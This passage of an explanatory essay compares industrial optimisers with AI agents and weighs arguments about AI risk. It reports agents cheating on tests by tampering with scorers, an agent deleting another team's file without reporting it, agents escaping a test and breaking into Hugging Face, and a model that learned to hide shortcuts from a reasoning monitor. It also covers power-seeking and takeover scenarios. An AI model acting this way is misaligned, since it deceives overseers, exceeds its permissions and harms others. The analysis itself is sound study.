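Training a network on examples of optimising is a roundabout way to build an optimiser. The original program minimised f with a short, explicit rule, and a solver could have found b immediately. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that maximisers are hard to build on purpose, but better evidence that a network trained this way won't automatically become a reliable optimiser.

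### How rare are optimisers?

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model generating text is a dynamical system, meaning it moves from one state to the next according to some rule. Among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimise a fixed quantity have measure zero, so the chance of picking one at random would be zero. The researchers infer that AI systems won't act as optimisers unless people put considerable effort into making them do so. They add that random errors usually build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

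The argument from measure zero is weak, because a system can be close to optimal without being exactly optimal. For the leaking tank, the best controller removes about 61.8 per cent of the error every minute. This is a single point on a line, so a random choice would never hit it exactly. But a controller that removes 60 per cent performs only 0.06 per cent worse, and one that removes 50 per cent performs 3 per cent worse.

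Training doesn't select networks at random, either. Networks that can write working software must also be a tiny share of all possible networks, but companies have trained several. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to train for steadiness. One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the AI industry explicitly wants long-term coherence. Hägele and colleagues allow for this, since they only rule out getting optimisers without considerable effort.

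The LessWrong post itself objects that the measure would rate a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as almost completely incoherent, though it makes hardly any errors, and a rock as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that having a model with so little bias would put us in a much better position, and that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. That reply is fair for tasks with known right answers, but a test of science questions can't reveal much about a goal unrelated to science. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues more generally that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

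The models are also old. Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, well before agents could do a day's programming. Their main finding may still hold for newer models, since it concerns the kind of errors that remain, not their number. But if agents now make far fewer errors over long tasks, inconsistency is less of an obstacle to pursuing a goal than it was.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception for any bias that comes from training a model on an objective that differs from what people intended. Making the model more capable won't remove this bias, and they worry that it would come to dominate as other errors shrink.

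### Do language models have a utility function?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found much more order in language models' preferences. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), they repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, across about 500 outcomes. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen to fit the answers to the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

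where Φ is again the bell curve's cumulative probability. If x has a utility of 1, y has a utility of 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Their utilities for lotteries were closer to the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that a life in one country was worth several lives in another, which OpenAI presumably did not intend.

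The results are good evidence that a utility function can summarise many of a model's answers. This is more impressive than fitting a function to the habitual driver, because the formula predicts many comparisons from one number and one spread per outcome. But the results don't show that the model calculates utilities and picks the highest. Survey answers are also stated preferences, and people who study social media have learned not to assume that behaviour will match them. Mazeika and colleagues did ask some open-ended questions, and the larger models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance but far below the rate expected of a strict maximiser.

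Mazeika's findings are compatible with Hägele's, because a model can give consistent answers to short questions about which of two outcomes is better and still stray from its goal during a long task.

### Cheating on the test

A language model is subject to Goodhart failures even though it doesn't calculate an objective when it runs, because its training optimised a proxy. If training rewards a model for writing programs that pass tests, it can teach the model to write programs that pass the tests without doing the job. AI researchers call this **reward hacking** or specification gaming.

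The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The test counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

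| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, somebody asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The van program that left every parcel at the bakery failed in much the same way. Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

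Other tests also show that the problem is widespread. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had agents search for a hidden piece of text in a computer system, and counted them as cheating if they broke an explicit rule or went outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats these rates as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cheating. The problem also occurs outside programming and hacking. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task, five of which didn't involve code, and every model they tested gamed most of the eight at a noticeable rate.

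More capable models don't necessarily cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, and it cheated least in Gray Swan's test, in 0.8 per cent of runs. AISI likewise found that the details of training matter as well as capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These results are encouraging because they suggest that Goodhart failures need not get worse as systems improve. Still, companies run agents in huge numbers, so even a 0.8 per cent rate would mean many cases of cheating.

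### Are the cheats maximising anything?

An agent that cheats might be pursuing a high score or repeating a habit that training reinforced. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's cheating depended on its beliefs about whether anybody was watching, how capable the grader was and whether partial success earned points. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, this dependence is a sign that the model was aiming at a result, because a crude habit would not change with its beliefs about the grader.

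Other evidence fits imitation better. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An agent that wanted a high score might copy a method that had worked, but most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which is a poor way to maximise a score.

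The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of teammates' attempts, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If these agents have an objective, it depends heavily on the behaviour of other agents. Engineers can read a refinery controller's objective in its code, and it doesn't change with the behaviour of neighbouring controllers.

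### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Companies try to train the cheating away, but a penalty for cheating needs some way to detect it, and the detection method is another proxy. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then reduce the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

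The model learned to mention its shortcuts less often during training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

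Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. The penalty probably caused this apparent fall, because in a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

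A control engineer would recognise the mistake, because the objective depended on a reading that the system could change without changing the thing it measured. A refinery controller can't alter its thermometer's reading in this way unless someone makes that reading one of the variables it can adjust. A language model chooses every word it writes, so it can alter any reading that depends on those words.

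### Where the breadth came from

The table compares the systems by how they choose when they run, after any training is over.

| System | How it chooses | Range of one trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches with a learned model for high scores | One game |
| DreamerV3 | Follows a trained policy | One task |
| V-JEPA 2 | Searches with a learned model for the goal picture | A robot arm's movements |
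| Language-model agent | Draws tokens from trained probabilities | Much of what people do on computers |

Broad capability has so far come mainly from systems that don't maximise an explicit objective when they run. Planners that do maximise one have learned their own models of their environment, but they still need people to provide a score or an image of the goal, and each works in a fairly narrow domain.

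Companies have spent far more on language models than on planners like V-JEPA 2, which explains some of the gap between them, so the comparison doesn't prove that explicit search can't become general. A trained network could also be searching internally. Erik Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents its own likely future moves when it chooses the next one, even with the program's ordinary search switched off. The network developed this form of look-ahead through training, without anyone programming it. But chess has one clear objective, and researchers have not yet found a comparable search in a language model that applies a single objective to everything the model does.

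## What the evidence means for arguments about AI risk

The industrial record can support both reassuring and alarming arguments about AI risk. To judge how much support it gives a view, a reader can ask how likely the evidence was if the view is true, and how likely if it is false. Bayes' rule turns the answers into a change of opinion:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

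Suppose a reader gives some danger a 20 per cent chance of being real. If the evidence was 90 per cent likely if the danger is real and 95 per cent likely if it is not, the chance falls to about 19 per cent. If the first figure was only 19 per cent and the second was still 95, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Nobody can measure these probabilities exactly, but rough guesses are enough to tell strong evidence from weak.

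### Decades of solvers that never sought power

One reassuring argument starts from how well behaved these programs have been.

1. Solvers and controllers have maximised explicit objectives for decades.
2. None of them has tried to gain power or to stop people from switching it off.
3. If maximising were dangerous in itself, some of them would have tried.
4. Therefore maximising is not dangerous in itself.

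The safe record of industrial optimisers doesn't show that general maximisers would be safe. A program that plans van routes only ranks orders of stops, so preventing the dispatcher from switching it off is not among the options it considers. People who fear general maximisers and people who don't both expected route planners to be safe, so the record doesn't favour either view.

The argument would be stronger if solvers were safe for a reason that still applied when they had more options to choose from. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered such a reason in 2012, in a critique that the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

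Karnofsky called this kind of program a **tool** and contrasted it with an **agent**. Both calculate which action A would do most to increase some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. A tool then explains the result to its user, whereas an agent carries out A. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can choose to build the tool. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to trick anybody, because its instructions for displaying the result don't include increasing P. He thought practically all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect the same of general AI.

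Industrial practice fits this only partly. ORION suggests a route to a driver, and Anne Dantzig treated her husband's menus as suggestions. But a refinery's MPC program adjusts the plant every minute without human approval, so it's an agent by Karnofsky's definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied with similar examples. A car's stability control acts without the driver's permission, and a high-frequency trading program trades without waiting for approval. Getting a person's approval each time would take too long and add too little.

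Yudkowsky also argued that explaining a plan is hard. If a chess program recommends a pawn move, its full reasons are a tree of billions of positions. If a medical program recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody can check that claim by reading the sequence. The program therefore has to select which information to present, and its designers need a way to score explanations. If they reward explanations that lead to good outcomes, a useful lie can score well. Rewarding accuracy is also a problem, because a patient who believes a gloomy forecast may give up treatment and make it come true.

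The engineer Eric Drexler gives a partial answer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). An AI adviser can set out the costs, benefits and risks of several options without being optimised to make the client pick one of them, in which case it gains nothing by steering the client. This removes one motive for deception, but the client still has to trust forecasts that nobody can check.

Karnofsky was right that powerful AI can run as a tool, but wrong to expect that it usually would. Companies have since built both tools and agents from the same models. A language model that answers questions becomes an agent when somebody lets it edit files and run programs, and by late 2026 people were giving such agents a day's work at a time.

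### Would a longer list of options lead to power-seeking?

The case for expecting this rests on **instrumental convergence**, the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as money, computing power and staying switched on. The philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The first and mildest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power. The third is much stronger, and an argument for catastrophe needs it: these agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

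How much a machine would gain by seizing control also matters. Suppose it would complete 90 per cent of its task if it behaved. Seizing control would let it complete all of the task, but a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If success would instead achieve a thousand times as much as behaving, a chance above 0.1 per cent is enough. Objectives for which more resources always help are therefore much more worrying than objectives that a machine can nearly satisfy while behaving.

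A goal's time horizon makes a similar difference. Grace observes that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better play. She also doubts that companies have much reason to train AI with goals a century away, since people rarely plan that far ahead.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to prove that optimal behaviour tends to seek power. In a small example, a machine can move into any of four states and must then stay there. It is switched off in one state and running in the other three. If we assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states in every possible order, the highest reward goes to a running state in 18 of the 24 orders, so staying on is the best choice three quarters of the time. Their theorem covers far more complicated choices. If the possible futures after one action include a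 copy of all those after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second.

Thorstad objects that this argument depends on how one counts states. Engineers could replace the single "off" state with a large, closed network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep forever. With nine such states and three ordinary ones, a harmless state has the highest reward in three quarters of the possible reward orderings. If the counting argument is sound, engineers can make most machines safe this way. If a clever machine would see that the nine states are much the same, then we can infer little about its choice from the number of states, and the original argument fails too.

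Training doesn't assign rewards in a random order, either. The claim that optimisers are vanishingly rare among possible systems had the same weakness, although people used it to reassure rather than alarm. These objections show that the theorem doesn't prove that a catastrophe will happen, but they don't show that a capable agent with a badly chosen goal would be safe.

Solvers were almost certain not to seek power, whether or not a general maximiser would. The fact that they don't shouldn't change a reader's estimate of the danger that a general maximiser would seek power, unless the reader believed that every maximiser does so regardless of its options.

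Language-model agents provide better evidence than industrial optimisers because they can choose from a much wider range of actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers, gaining access to another organisation's computers as a means to a score. Such an incident is perhaps two or three times as likely if capable agents tend to exceed their authority whenever it is useful as it is if they don't. But the agents sought very little power, and only for a short task, so the incident is very weak evidence about whether such agents would try to disempower humanity.

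### Reaching general capability by another route

A second reassuring argument relies on how much help narrow maximisers need.

1. Narrow maximisers work because people supply their options, model and objective.
2. Nobody can supply these for the whole world.
3. Therefore engineers will achieve general capability with other designs first.
4. Those designs will lack the dangers of a general maximiser.

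UPS needed six days of work to prepare each delivery route for its software, and nobody could do the equivalent for everything that happens on Earth. This is good evidence that people won't build a general maximiser by hand.

Drexler describes what might come first. He expects a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, including some that develop new services. Together, the services would have general intelligence, and agents would be only one kind of product. In medical research, for example, some systems would plan experiments and others would model cells or criticise proposals, while people decided what to fund and which trials to allow. No single machine would need to be given the goal of curing cancer, so people would not have to worry about how a machine with that goal might get test subjects.

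He also disputes the assumption that more optimisation always means more danger. A racing car optimised for speed can't carry a busload of passengers. If an AI system has a bounded task and its designers penalise it for using computation and causing side effects, optimising it will tend to remove abilities that the task doesn't need. Refineries are already organised a little like this, since the program that searches for the most profitable operation doesn't move the valves.

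Drexler was partly right, since language models became broadly capable without maximising an explicit objective when they run. But he also thought that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, and a single language model can now translate a letter and write a program that plans a delivery route. Companies put much of their effort into broad networks, so there is breadth within single models as well as across collections of specialised ones.

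Machines may be able to supply the missing parts even if people cannot. Planners such as MuZero learn their own models, and language models can formulate small planning problems for a solver. Machines have done least to supply the objective. A company could combine a language model that proposes options, a learned model that predicts their results and a search that chooses among them. Industrial experience gives no reason to think this is impossible, though errors in the learned model would matter more as the search got stronger.

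### Do advanced systems have to become maximisers?

Some people expect other designs to turn into maximisers anyway. Suppose a machine will pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. After all three swaps, it has an apple again and is three pence poorer. They argue that a sophisticated machine would avoid such losses, and that its preferences would therefore satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and it would act like an expected-utility maximiser.

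The philosopher Adam Bales examined this reasoning and found a fault at each step. One of the conditions is that preferences don't jump at tiny changes in probability, but nobody has shown that breaking it leads to a guaranteed loss. The closest result is that someone who breaks it may pay a fixed amount to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which could be reasonable if the possible outcome is terrible enough.

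Bales also doubts that avoiding every possible loss is worth the effort. Companies survive fierce competition although their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board will vote for each change until it is back at the plan it started with. But outsiders rarely know enough about a board's preferences to profit from this. A machine might do better to use its computing power to understand the stock market than to remove every inconsistency from its preferences.

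Even if the argument worked, it would predict very little unless we knew something about the machine's goals, because a utility function can fit any behaviour. For example, a trading program that valued making only legal trades above all else would be a perfectly consistent maximiser that never broke the law for profit. Bales still thinks that development may push AI towards maximising, especially where somebody is likely to exploit it, and that weaker conclusion seems right.

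Grace adds that a machine trying to become more consistent may fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that these preferences are circular and decides that oranges are worth no more than pears. But it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

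A system can be dangerous without maximising anything, so a reader who accepts all this might still worry. Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky, replied to Grace that narrow non-optimisers "can exist but won't matter". They plainly matter to the economy, since PID controllers run most industrial loops, but Soares presumably meant that a world full of harmless machines is no protection if somebody also builds a dangerous one. Drexler answers that people would already have advanced services by then, and could use them for security and strategic advice. This might work, but only if the defenders have those services in time and use them.

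The premise about safety is therefore much weaker than the premise about which design comes first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were language models with no explicit objective to maximise. Such models tend to make inconsistent mistakes, which may hinder a long campaign against their operators, but they can still do serious damage.

So far, systems that search for the best plan have remained fairly narrow while language models have become broad. This outcome was perhaps 80 per cent likely if general maximisers are much harder to build than other capable systems. If they are about equally hard, it was still perhaps 40 per cent likely, because companies have spent much more on language models. A reader who started at even odds should now give about a two-thirds chance to general maximisers being much harder to build. Their estimate of the danger from AI should change much less, because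 much of that danger doesn't depend on maximising.

### Proxies in stronger systems

The failures of industrial optimisers also support an alarming argument.

1. Narrow systems that optimise proxies already do harm.
2. Stronger systems will optimise their proxies harder and have more options.
3. Optimising a proxy harder makes the harm worse.
4. Therefore stronger systems will do more harm, possibly enough to be catastrophic.

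Thorstad quotes Russell's example of a superintelligent machine that people ask to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person tumours, because this is the fastest way to test its drugs.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a slower failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is best at pursuing goals that people can measure. It may be easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, or to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. As companies and governments hand more decisions to such systems, the measurements could keep improving while people gradually lose their ability to steer society. He also describes a more sudden disaster, in which training has produced systems that seek influence for themselves.

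The evidence for the first premise is real but modest. Twitter's ranking showed people political posts they wanted less than the ones they would otherwise have seen, but experiments have found only small and inconsistent effects on political attitudes. The third premise is false as a general law, because results on the real goal can keep improving however hard a machine optimises a proxy for it. In Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra also cheated less than weaker models.

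Thorstad doubts that Russell's example fits modern AI. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everybody tumours, it refused and gave preventing suffering as its reason. This is good evidence that language models don't take instructions as literally as a solver does, but weaker evidence about how they behave, because an agent can answer a question correctly and still cheat on a task.

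### Learning what a face looks like

Grace has a more general reason to hope. Yudkowsky warned that leaving a single item, such as the dislike of boredom, off a list of human values could ruin the future. She compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a network trained on photographs almost never leaves it out. A machine that learns values from many examples might likewise get them nearly right, which she thinks may be good enough.

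Soares replied that he would be impressed when the most face-like image a machine can find looks human. The two of them have different operations in mind. A face generator produces typical examples, much as a language model samples likely words. If a program instead searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, it can find a strange pattern that scores well because of the detector's errors.

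These operations can have such different results because a large search is much more likely than a single draw to find the proxy's worst errors. Grace's analogy is therefore quite reassuring about systems that imitate good examples, but much less reassuring about systems that search hard for the highest score on a learned measure. How hard future systems will search matters more here than how well they know what people value.

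### Visible, bounded and repaired

The best objection to the alarming argument is that past failures were visible and limited, and people fixed them. Dantzig noticed the vinegar in his diet plan before following it, UPS halted its first tests, and Google removed advertisements after finding that people had learned to ignore them. People who expect a catastrophe have to explain why the failures of stronger systems would be different.

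It is already getting harder to see when an optimiser goes wrong. Anyone could see that the vinegar on Dantzig's menu was a mistake, but detecting what a feed does to people takes a large experiment. In the Google training run that Dragan and Popa described, a penalty that accidentally covered the model's written reasoning led it to mention its shortcuts less often. Christiano's scenario depends on the same problem, because people who judge a system by its reports may not notice when the reports stop matching reality.

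Engineers can keep failures bounded for longer by restricting what a system can do. A refinery controller can't move a valve beyond its limits, and a company can refuse to let an agent spend money or delete shared files. But each restriction also makes the agent less useful. The agent in Gray Swan's storage test needed permission to delete files to free any space, and that permission also let it delete the wrong file. The limits can also fail, as they did in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

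Repairing an optimiser depends on having another way to do its work. UPS could stop its tests because its drivers still knew how to deliver parcels without the software. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. Humans would have no other way to get the work done, and the system would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing the change. A company could lose its alternative long before that, by losing the staff who knew how to do the job by hand.

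Somebody also has to want to fix a faulty proxy. Google and Instagram fixed proxies that were hurting their own businesses. They would have had less reason to act if the harm had fallen on other people.

Each of the three conditions could fail gradually. Visibility seems the least likely to last, because agents write many of the reports people use to judge them. Bounds can last as long as people are willing to give up some usefulness, and repair can last as long as they keep other ways of getting the work done.

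Narrow systems were almost certain to fail sometimes by optimising a proxy, whether or not stronger systems will cause a catastrophe. These failures are therefore good evidence that proxies go wrong, but they should hardly change a reader's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Evidence about trends is more useful. The low cheating rate of a very capable model was perhaps twice as likely if developers can keep such failures under control as if they can't. The other model's learning to conceal its shortcuts was perhaps twice as likely if they can't. On those guesses the two findings cancel out, and a reader should end up about as worried as before.

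### What buyers will put up with

The last argument relies on customers.

1. A system that maximises too hard does damage when its model or objective is slightly wrong.
2. Some of this damage falls on whoever bought the system.
3. Buyers prefer systems that give them what they want without such damage.
4. Therefore the market will limit how hard AI systems maximise.

Grace makes this argument partly by taking the fears about maximisers seriously. If a slightly wrong objective can destroy the world, milder versions of the same problem should cause smaller accidents, which would put customers off. She expects buyers to settle for a system that achieves much of what they want with tolerable side effects. Employers often make a similar choice, preferring staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

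Industry has behaved much as she would expect. Control engineers penalise large moves to make their controllers gentler, and planners accept a slightly worse objective in exchange for a plan that survives errors in the data. The final gains from optimisation are often very small. In the leaking tank, a controller slightly off the optimum did almost as well as the best one.

The main reply is that competition can make the last few per cent of performance extremely valuable. If two companies bid for a contract worth £10 million, the one that can do the work for £50,000 less may win all of it. Grace herself notes that better performance in a contest remains valuable for as long as the opponent keeps improving too. A buyer who is happy with a cautious system may have to replace it when a rival gets a more aggressive one.

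But companies compete on real results, and fragile plans do badly in practice. A manager who followed the optimal PILOT4 plan would quickly find that it broke its constraints. Competition should therefore reward robust systems eventually, but this can take a while because the company that wins a contract is often the one whose software underestimated the costs. Its rivals lose business immediately, before it takes its own losses.

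Who bears the harm from a mistake matters more than how strong the competition is. The owner of a refinery pays for a damaged furnace, but a social media company loses little if its feed makes strangers angrier with each other. Grace accepts this, and expects the market to produce more agency than would be best for society because some of the harm falls on others.

Drexler thinks competition will affect some decisions much more than others. Missile guidance and financial trading reward speed, so people will let machines act, but strategy usually allows time for thought. If a machine can make an excellent strategic decision, it can also suggest several excellent options, and leaders can keep their authority by choosing among them. This argument is plausible for a government planning its defence over decades, but less reassuring about Christiano's slower scenario, in which control passes to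 machines through many ordinary decisions that nobody thinks of as strategic.

Some buyers may want power more than reliability. Karnofsky considered a programmer who releases an agent to outrace everyone else. He argued that such a person would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore a theory of safe AI too, so he recommended security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Market restraint wouldn't do much to stop such a programmer either.

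Grace also points out that the usual argument for AI catastrophe seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from those of humanity, seek power, and can do things far beyond any individual, yet people generally manage the problems they cause. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks a powerful system with the wrong goals must cause disaster. However, a corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. AI agents may be less likely to resist in these ways, given that most agents in Vaid's experiments started cheating after they saw a teammate do it.

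Industrial engineers would be perhaps 90 per cent likely to show the caution they do if markets generally restrain maximising. They would still be perhaps 60 per cent likely to show it if competition generally pushes systems to the limit, because most control loops gain little from an optimiser. Someone who started at even odds would therefore move to 3 to 2, or a 60 per cent chance that markets generally restrain maximising. Most of this evidence comes from plants whose owners pay for their own accidents, so it should count for less where an AI system's mistakes mainly harm other people.
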